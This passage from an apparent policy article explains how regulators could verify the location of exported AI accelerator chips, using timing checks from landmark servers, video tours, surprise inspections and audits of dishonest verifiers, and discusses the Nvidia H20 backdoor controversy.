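In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking in exported chips. White House official Michael Kratsios soon confirmed that the US government had discussed software or physical changes to track chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. Nvidia responded to the controversy with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

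The CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act forbids all three, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. The clause doesn't stop a company from adding one voluntarily.

The technical reply is better, because a chip that signs random numbers doesn't need any function that lets an outsider read its data or turn it off. Nvidia has also made its monitoring program, Fleet Intelligence, open source, so buyers can read its code. They still can't check the rest of the chip's firmware this way, and a Chinese buyer who distrusts Nvidia has no reason to accept the company's word about the rest.

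This matters less for a check in Malaysia than for an agreement between the United States and China. Under such an agreement, each side would probably want its own experts to examine the firmware, and would then need attestation to confirm that the accelerators run the version they examined.

### From a slow reply to an inspection

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using timing continuously and saving site visits for high-risk exports and suspicious results. For the company in Johor, the routine might look like this:

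1. The three landmarks time every accelerator at a random moment each day and retry the slow ones for up to an hour.
2. If the whole building is slow, the regulator measures again from a closer landmark and gives the company a few days to explain.
3. If only some chips are slow, or chips are silent without a valid reason, an auditor asks for a live video tour the same day. The auditor chooses which racks to see and has staff hold up a code, so they can't simply play a recording.
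4. If doubts remain, inspectors arrive without notice and test the chips with their own equipment.
5. If chips are missing, Commerce stops further exports to the company and investigators try to trace the chips.

A video tour is useful for deciding which site to visit first, but it shouldn't be enough to close a case. CSET judged video inspections insufficiently secure, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could replace the camera feed with a fake generated by AI in real time.

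Asking for an explanation also warns the operator, which undermines the surprise that Rehman considers essential to an inspection. So the regulator should ask only when a poor connection is plausible, and should inspect without asking first when chips stop responding but their neighbours respond quickly.

Inspectors also need to visit some sites that have never failed, because a copied key passes every check. Avellar and Grunewald recall that international nuclear inspectors relied heavily on checks of individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Random visits are a slow way to find a few cheats. If five of 500 sites used copied keys, 20 random visits would have only about a 19% chance of including any of them. The regulator would do better to favour sites with suspicious shipping records or tips from employees.

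### When the verifiers disagree

Suppose the Singapore landmark reports 2 milliseconds for a chip in Johor, while Kuala Lumpur and Batam each report 20. The results are consistent, because congestion could have slowed the other two replies, but they are worth investigating because Batam is only about 20 km from Singapore and would normally get a similar result. The chip has only one endorsement, so it fails for now because f = 1 requires two.

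The regulator first has all three landmarks measure again at the same time. If the other two then get quick replies, congestion was the likely cause and the chip passes. If they don't, the regulator can bring in a replacement near Singapore that runs different software and belongs to a different company. A quick reply to the replacement would give the chip its second endorsement. If the replacement gets only slow replies, the regulator has reason to suspect the original Singapore landmark.

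An audit of that landmark starts with its position, which inspectors and neighbouring landmarks can check. The regulator can also test whether the landmark's operator reports times honestly by keeping a few accelerators of its own in secret locations. If one of these is in Tokyo, more than 5,000 km away, aareport from Singapore of a reply in 2 milliseconds must be false. The test accelerators need ordinary entries in the register, because a bribed operator might falsify times only for the smuggler's chips and would report the true time if it recognised a test.

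The regulator should still require two endorsements during the audit. If it suspended the Singapore landmark and accepted one endorsement from the remaining pair, a dishonest operator in Batam could get an honest competitor suspended and then approve smuggled chips alone. With only two landmarks left, one more failure would stop legitimate chips from passing, so it makes sense to have a replacement ready.

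If the audit shows that the landmark lied, the regulator has to review the endorsements it saved. Any chip that passed with exactly two endorsements, one of them from that landmark, no longer has enough and needs a new check. Chips with two other endorsements can keep their result, as long as no other landmark lied.
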